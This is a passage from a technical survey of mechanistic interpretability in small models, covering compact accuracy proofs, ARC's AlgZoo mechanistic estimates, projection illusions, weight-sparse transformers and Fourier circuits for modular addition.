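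The data may not fully explain why the model is hard to interpret. An arbitrary table with 25 entries and five possible answers contains 25 × log₂ 5, or about 58, bits of information. No rule can compress it, so any explanation of the model's answers has to include the table in some form. But the way the model stores each entry could still have been simple to describe, and the researcher thinks the best arrangement of the weights may be inherently messy. The fuzzy models in sparse modular addition also have vectors without a recognisable pattern, even though that task has a clear rule.

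A better test would train the same architecture on addition modulo 5, which also has 25 pairs and five answers. If those models were consistently readable and the memorising models weren't, the arbitrary table would probably be what makes the memorising models hard to read. The researcher suggested adding a training penalty that favours readable structure, but that requires a measure of readability. The head-weighting experiment remained inconclusive because it, too, lacked a clear criterion for understanding the mechanism.

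### Proving accuracy without running every input

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose judging an explanation by using it to prove that the model reaches a certain accuracy, rather than by anyone's impression of a plot. The proof should take much less computation than testing every input. A better explanation should give a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both.

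Their models find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They are one-layer transformers with one attention head, 32 coordinates and no feed-forward network. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, which is few enough to test them all. Across 151 seeds, the average accuracy was 99.92%.

The researchers interpreted one model and then confirmed the main measurements on the others. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. With one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets only a little over half of the attention, but that is enough for the model to output 50. The queries and keys have 32 coordinates, but the attention scores depend almost entirely on one direction, whose strength in the table of scores is about 620 times that of the next. The head is therefore close to the one-coordinate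 case, where a constant query always selects the largest key.

One proof uses the fact that attention outputs are weighted averages. Consider the input 50 9 35 20. Suppose the model gives the right answer on every input where the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and at most one other value appears, either 9 or 35. Then it must also be right when 9 and 35 occur together, so the proof only has to check inputs with up to three different numbers. Shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of the number.

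| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without tracking shared variation | 2 million | 34.9% |

All four figures are averages over the same models. Some guarantees are lower because their proofs use the worst case for whatever they don't calculate, not because any model was less accurate. Suppose one part of a score is y and another part is 10 − y plus a small error between −1 and 1, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always at least 9. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives 0 and −1, so the guaranteed total is only −1. Moving the average of the second part into the first recovers the bound of 9. The same change raises the guarantee from 34.9% to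 70.2%.

A similar problem limits the whole approach. The parts of a model that look like noise may nearly cancel in practice, but unless we know why, a proof has to allow for them adding up in the most damaging way. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They also couldn't find a much shorter proof for the copying part, and they acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the model.

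Still, the criterion reflects a real difference between models. Among the 151 models, those whose attention was closer to having a single direction got higher guarantees from proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes a framework for judging mechanistic explanations, credits compact proofs with rewarding both accuracy and simplicity.

The hand-set recall model already has a compact proof, because its two inequalities and the limit on stray attention cover every window that contains an even number. For each query, the same calculation on the trained model would use one term for each of the twelve tokens and one for each of the eight positions. If the inequalities held by a large enough margin, they would verify the attention step for all 36 million windows. If not, the shortfall would measure how far the trained model departs from the explanation.

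### Estimating accuracy from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has adopted this standard. In January 2026, it released a set of test cases for the standard, described in its post *AlgZoo*. The test cases are transformers and recurrent networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, grouped into four families, one for each task. The post doesn't specify which families are transformers, but the three models it analyses are all recurrent networks, so the results don't directly show how hard a tiny transformer is to explain.

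ARC treats an explanation of a trained model as a mechanistic estimate of the model's performance, one deduced from the weights rather than measured on sample inputs. For a model that chooses among ten answers, 10% would be a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, though a very poor one.

One of the two ways ARC judges such estimates is to compare their squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. At a true accuracy of 95.3%, testing 10,000 random inputs gives an answer that is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points, so a method with the same computing budget must be at least that accurate to match sampling. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do this if it receives suitable advice about the model. ARC's *Competing with sampling* defends this conjecture, which ARC calls the matching sampling principle.

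The other measure, surprise accounting, counts bits. If an explanation depends on a check that could equally well have come out either way, the check costs one bit. A coincidence with a probability of 1 in 2,048 costs 11 bits. Any remaining surprise about the model's actual accuracy is added to the total. ARC considers a model fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the model. (Choosing the best of 1,024 random models, for example, would be ten bits of optimisation.)

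### A network with ten parameters

All three networks that ARC analyses look for the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest reads only two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. It has two hidden units, which we can call g and h. ARC's analysis leads to a version with hand-set weights that is always right. Both units start at zero, and each new number x updates them together:

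g ← ReLU(−g + h + x)
h ← ReLU(g − h − x)

The first position gets the score g − h and the second gets h − g. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the units go from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (2, 0). The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. After any first number x₀, g − h equals x₀, even if x₀ is negative. After the second number x₁, the units are therefore ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and exactly one of them is active unless the numbers are equal.

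The trained network is less exact. Its weights have the same signs, but for a positive x₀ the units end at ReLU(x₁ − p x₀) and ReLU(r x₀ − x₁), where p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. When the two numbers are far apart, only one unit is active and the answer is right. When they are close, both are active, and the second position's score minus the first's is

α(p x₀ − x₁) + β(r x₀ − x₁)

for two positive readout strengths α and β. The sign changes at exactly the right place, x₁ = x₀, only if α(1 − p) = β(r − 1). A negative x₀ leads to a second equation of the same kind. Training therefore didn't have to make every weight equal to 1. It only had to balance two pairs of errors, and in both cases the resulting coefficients of x₀ and x₁ agree to about 1 part in 2,048.

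On a plot of x₀ against x₁, the network's boundary deviates from the correct diagonal by about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin. The test inputs come from a normal distribution, which makes all directions equally likely, so the estimated error rate is (1/2,048)/2π, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. Random sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs for similar precision.

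ARC's surprise account comes to 40 bits:

- 10 bits for the signs of the parameters
- 4 bits for whether each weight between the hidden units is larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for comparing the coefficients where only one unit is active
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities.

The 4 bits for comparing coefficients look unnecessary. Where only one unit is active, the ratio of the coefficients is a weight that the previous step already compared with 1. So the total depends partly on how concisely someone writes the explanation. There is also no exact figure to compare the total with. ARC says only that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the model, since training probably had to make the coefficients almost equal.

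### Networks with 32 and 432 parameters

The next network has four hidden units, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, while a hand-built version reaches 99.99%. Checking every combination of active and inactive units would add too much surprise even at this size, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases. The resulting estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it more or less fully understands the network.

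The third network has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the list, so ARC looked for units with recognisable roles. Units 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, unit 2 takes the sum of the two units' previous values, and unit 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, if any. Unit 7 records how far the new number falls short of the largest so far. With idealised weights, the list 1, 3, 2, 5 produces these values:

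| New number | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Largest so far (sum) | Unit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Units 1 and 6 compare the new number with the maximum of a list that leaves out one recent entry. This is useful because removing the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum. ARC extended the idea to all ten positions and built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

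But the hand-built network needs 22 hidden units, so the trained network with 16 can't be a copy of it. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained units to units in its own design. It also didn't calculate how the small deviations from the idealised weights add up. ARC therefore considers its explanation incomplete. It has set a public challenge to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, the method also has to work on average when someone adds noise to the weights.

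Readers soon tried to explain the network in comments on the post. One found that a linear formula describes units 1, 6, 7 and 8 well. The formula's inputs are the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared.

Keane sorted most of the units into comparators, "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons". Removing almost any unit hurt accuracy badly, so the network seems to use them all. In his account, the values of the hidden units move along a spiral as the network reads the list, and the readout converts the angle into a position. An offset about a quarter of the size indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. In later notes, Keane worked out which units are active at each step. The steps then become linear, so he could combine them into a single matrix for each pair of positions the two largest numbers can occupy.

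One of Keane's findings shows how far a good description can be from ARC's standard. When he set every input except the two largest to zero, the network was right 100% of the time. The other eight numbers must therefore cause its 4.7% error rate. An explanation of only how the network handles the two largest numbers would predict 100% accuracy, which is about as good an estimate as testing 20 random inputs would give. Another participant asked Keane whether he could turn his account into a mechanistic estimate, which would require deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied that he was getting close, but the code he then posted still didn't include such an estimate.

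One possible objection to ARC's standard is that it doesn't require anyone to understand the explanation. An algorithm might estimate a network's accuracy very precisely using millions of intermediate quantities that nobody could follow. ARC largely accepts this and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. It cares more about uses such as estimating the probability of very rare failures, which sampling could easily miss.

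There has been progress on that narrower goal. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that beats sampling on wide feed-forward networks with random weights by calculating how each layer changes the distribution of the inputs. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, and in practice a small fraction of those operations takes up most of the running time. ARC has since started a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve on its methods for such networks. But random weights contain no learned algorithm, so these methods haven't had to handle the kind of structure that makes the 432-parameter network difficult.

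## Few dimensions compared with other routes to a readable model

Training a model in two dimensions makes its vectors visible but limits what it can do. Researchers who need a more capable model can train a wide one, then project its vectors onto a few dimensions or tabulate its attention scores. They can also train a wide model with most of its weights set to zero.

### Projecting a wide model onto a few dimensions

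Friedman and colleagues measured how much a projection changes an attention head in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. Their main models learn to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. Each model has two layers, one head per layer and 32-dimensional vectors. The first layer computes the nesting depth at each position, and the second uses the depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

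To simplify the second head, the researchers collected its keys and queries on 1,000 training strings. They used singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to find the directions that account for most of these vectors. They projected every key and query onto the top few directions, recalculated the attention and left the rest of the model unchanged. In other versions, they replaced each key and query with the centre of its nearest cluster, or gave all the attention to the highest-scoring key.

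On new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, the four-dimensional version made the same prediction as the original model almost every time. On unfamiliar patterns, its predictions differed considerably from those of the original, which was still almost always right. On strings nested more deeply than in training, the original got about 75% right, and an eight-dimensional version failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. Giving all the attention to the top key instead made the model slightly better than the original on these deeper strings.

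The failures probably occur because the strongest directions encode coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even. These facts are usually enough for familiar strings, but unfamiliar strings depend more on finer differences that the projection removes.

Larger models that predict the next character of Java code, with four layers and four 64-dimensional heads per layer, showed a similar effect. When the researchers simplified one head at a time, the simplified model matched the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest where the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Cutting one particular head to 16 dimensions reduced agreement on such words to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. Disagreement did not clearly increase on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because the surrounding text in real code often indicates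 which bracket comes next.

A model trained with two-dimensional queries and keys avoids this error. The plot shows every direction, so the plotted scores are the ones the model uses, on both familiar and unfamiliar strings. However, the model may never acquire abilities that a wide model has but its projection may leave out.

A verbal description can oversimplify even a two-dimensional model. Saying that the recall model attends to the latest even number implies that the top-scoring key gets all the attention. That is wrong for the hand-set version with the short query, where several 4s can together receive more attention than a later 6.

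### Reading attention scores token by token

In a one-layer model, each vector that enters the attention step depends only on a token and its position. Leaving position aside, the score between a query token s and a key token t is

(W_Q e_s) · (W_K e_t)

which is a single number whether the vectors have two coordinates or two thousand. We can therefore write out all the scores in a table, with a row for each query token and a column for each key token. Another table can list how much each token would raise the logit of each possible output if it received all the attention. If the model has no feed-forward network or normalisation, attention adds a weighted average of that table's rows to the logits.

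Qi and Zhong used such tables at a four-day machine learning bootcamp in January 2023 to explain transformers that sort lists of numbers. Their models have 56 coordinates, about 15,000 parameters, one layer and one attention head, with no feed-forward network or normalisation.

One model receives ten different whole numbers from 0 to 14 and writes them in ascending order. Its score table is almost triangular because each number attends to larger numbers, most strongly to those closest to it in value. In the output table, each number mainly raises its own logit. After writing a number, the model therefore selects the next larger one in the list and writes that. It correctly sorted all 3,003 possible sets of numbers.

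The table also revealed a flaw. At each number, the model pays more attention to that number than to numbers six or more above it. This could cause a mistake only if the next number in the sorted list is exactly six higher, which happens in nine of the 3,003 sets. The input with the highest loss was a shuffled version of one of these sets, 0 and 6 through 14. Qi and Zhong suspect that the model sorts all nine correctly because it saw them in training.

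Another model sorts lists of up to ten numbers, with repeats allowed. It has no causal mask and works out every place in the sorted list separately. For place k, counting from 0, each candidate x gets a score that is equivalent to

Σ_i min(0, a_i − x) + (k + 0.5)x

where the a_i are the numbers in the list. Raising x by 1 adds k + 0.5 and subtracts 1 for each listed number that is x or less. The score therefore rises until x reaches the right number and falls after that. For the list 7 2 4 and k = 1, the candidates 3, 4 and 5 score 3.5, 4 and 3.5, so the model picks 4.

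The tables fit this formula well. The numbers from 0 to 8 receive roughly equal attention, and each one's effect on the logits is a line that bends at that number. The marker at the start of the list supplies the (k + 0.5)x term, because the attention it receives grows with k. In a million extra tests, this model made two mistakes. In one, it sorted 9 0 9 9 9 9 9 9 as 0 5 9 9 9 9 9 9.

A third model also had to sort lists with repeats, but it had a causal mask and could see the numbers it had already written. It sorted only 98.6% of random lists correctly, even though seeing those numbers should have made the task easier. Its score table resembles the equal-attention method for the numbers 0 to 4 and the next-larger-number method for 5 to 9. Qi and Zhong think the model mixes the two but say they aren't completely sure. A table, like a plot of the plane, can show every score without making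 the algorithm obvious. When Qi and Zhong made the query ignore the last number written, accuracy rose to 100%, which suggests that access to this number had led training to a worse solution.

Much of the explanation of the recall model doesn't depend on its two dimensions either. The argument that splits each score into a token term and a position term works at any width.

The plane is more useful after the attention step, where we can colour every point by the prediction that follows from it. A table of each token's effect doesn't determine that prediction, because a feed-forward network responds to the combined attention output and the separate effects no longer simply add up. Tables of attention scores also grow with the square of the vocabulary, from 144 scores for 12 tokens to 2.5 billion for 50,000. In a model with several layers, the vectors that enter the later attention steps depend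 on the rest of the string, so no fixed table of tokens contains all their scores.

### Training wide models with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made models readable by removing connections instead of dimensions. They trained the models to predict Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. During training, they gradually lowered the share of weights that could be nonzero, from all of them to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

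The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it while every other unit was held at its average value. They called this part a circuit and measured its size by its number of connections. At the same overall loss on code, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on it.

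The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One hidden unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and the sign of another shows whether the mark is single or double. A later attention head uses the first unit's output as its key and the second's as its value. The query is a constant positive number, so the head attends to the quotation mark and copies its type. This head's queries and keys need only one coordinate, although the sparse models have thousands.

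Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far and uses a high average as a sign of nesting. If this explanation is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and mislead the model, and it did. Such lists also misled dense models of similar ability, which is strong evidence for the explanation because nobody used those models to develop it. However, Gao and colleagues chose this circuit and the two others they examined closely because they looked simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's work.

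With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. A wider model has more possible positions for nonzero weights and fewer nonzero weights per unit, so there is less need for one unit to serve several purposes.

This is the opposite of what low-dimensional training does to width. The sparsity constraint also gives training a reason to line features up with particular coordinates, because rotating a sparse model would turn most of its zeros into other numbers. Low dimensionality gives no such reason, since rotating the plane of a two-dimensional model changes nothing.

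Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still list both problems in their 2026 review. To partly get around them, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with linear maps to translate between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon.

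A small circuit for one task doesn't show what its weights do elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those tokens. The weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply recovered at most 25%. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of all positions.

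The tests covered the sparse code model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model by Drori trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m.

| Model | Weights that passed on the text used to write the rule | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

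The figures cover only nonzero weights in the feed-forward layers. Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best model, 85% of these weights have no short rule that reliably describes when they matter. Even where such a rule exists, it doesn't explain what the weight does. One could run a similar test on the recall model's hidden units.

Circuit sizes also depend on the method used to find them. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) makes this point in its title and treats the level of sparsity as one factor that can affect a claim. The 16-fold figure therefore applies to one pruning method and is not a general measure of how much easier sparse models are to understand.

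### Modular addition in wider models

Researchers have studied modular addition at many widths, so it is a good test of whether two-dimensional solutions reappear in larger models. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) examines a one-layer model of addition modulo 113. The model's vectors have 128 coordinates, but the matrix that turns its hidden units into logits has a rank of about ten. The ten directions are a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, so the model in effect uses five circles.

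At frequency k, the number n is at an angle of 2πkn/p on its circle. To add a and b, the model gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

and adds up the scores from all the circles. Every cosine reaches its maximum when c is correct. When Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the model with the matching parts of this algorithm, performance didn't suffer and sometimes improved.

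One circle would be enough in principle, but several give a much larger margin between the correct answer and the best wrong one. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network for addition modulo 59 that uses the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. By the formula above, a single circle would give the correct answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answer 0.994, a margin of about 0.006. With all three circles, the scores are 3 and 1.94. This margin is nearly 190 times as large, because numbers that are next to each other on one circle are usually far apart on another.

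*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) describes this as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. Each circle narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the correct answer is the one in every set.

Zhong and colleagues argue that networks can use such circles in two ways. Their three-circle network gives both numbers equal attention, so it averages their embeddings. This is the pizza algorithm, which Muşat's circular models also use. Another network, with ordinary learned attention, seemed to add the two numbers' angles instead, much as one finds the time three hours after ten o'clock. This clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates, which attention can do. In a pizza network, but not in a clock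 network, the correct answer's score should depend on the difference between the two numbers. The two networks differed in roughly this way.

The researchers then trained models that mixed equal and learned attention in different proportions. Models with mostly equal attention tended to use the pizza algorithm, while those with mostly learned attention tended to use the clock. In wider models, the switch from pizza to clock happened at a higher share of learned attention. Many models used neither algorithm. Of the models that solved the task, 34% of those with one layer met the paper's strict standard for circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and nobody had worked out how those models add.

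*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes the division into clocks and pizzas. The researchers grouped the hidden units by frequency and looked at the inputs to each group together. In both kinds of network, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published, these inputs formed the same flat disc, with two principal components explaining over 99% of the variance. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two architectures were almost indistinguishable by this measure, and the researchers conclude that the clock doesn't arise in practice. But networks with the same disc at the hidden layer could still turn it into different output scores, so whether they use the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is.

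### Can a two-dimensional solution predict a wider one?

The discs are the best evidence that a wide model can contain a very low-dimensional mechanism. Their networks have 128-coordinate embeddings and 1,024 hidden units, yet each frequency takes up a single plane, and the pattern in that plane is the one Muşat plotted directly. The sparse quotation-mark circuit is another example, and clustering heads also appeared in some models with more than two dimensions.

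The task itself also gives a reason to expect the same shapes at different widths. A circle suits addition modulo p because moving p steps around it leads back to the start. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) uses such symmetries to predict embeddings. For multiplication modulo a prime, it predicts a circle with the numbers in a different order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat, so multiplying two numbers means adding their positions in this list, counting from 0. The prediction for addition also holds beyond transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that a recurrent network trained on modular addition relied on a few frequencies too.

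Symmetry doesn't determine everything, though. Most of the models that Zhong and colleagues trained didn't have circular embeddings, and the balance between their two algorithms shifted with width. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that these algorithms are the same, but they also found a different shape in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. In those networks, each frequency forms a torus in four dimensions. The disc is a projection of that torus, so a two-dimensional model could show only the projection.

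Some two-dimensional solutions also work only because the task is small. The tidiest models of sparse modular addition give each combination of relevant numbers its own cluster. Adding five numbers modulo 2 takes six clusters, but adding four numbers modulo 31 would take 46,376. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) trained one-layer transformers with 160 attention heads on the larger task and found frequency patterns in the heads, which the six clusters alone would have given little reason to expect.

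I think a two-dimensional solution is more useful for predicting how one part of a wide model behaves than how the whole model behaves. Muşat's circular models are weakest on nearly opposite numbers, and Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness when they removed all but one circle from their pizza network. Accuracy dropped to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. It was 91.4% with three circles, and 100% with those three plus another three that place nearly opposite numbers close together. A plane can hold only one of these circles, so a two-dimensional model can show the weakness but not how the wider network compensates for it.
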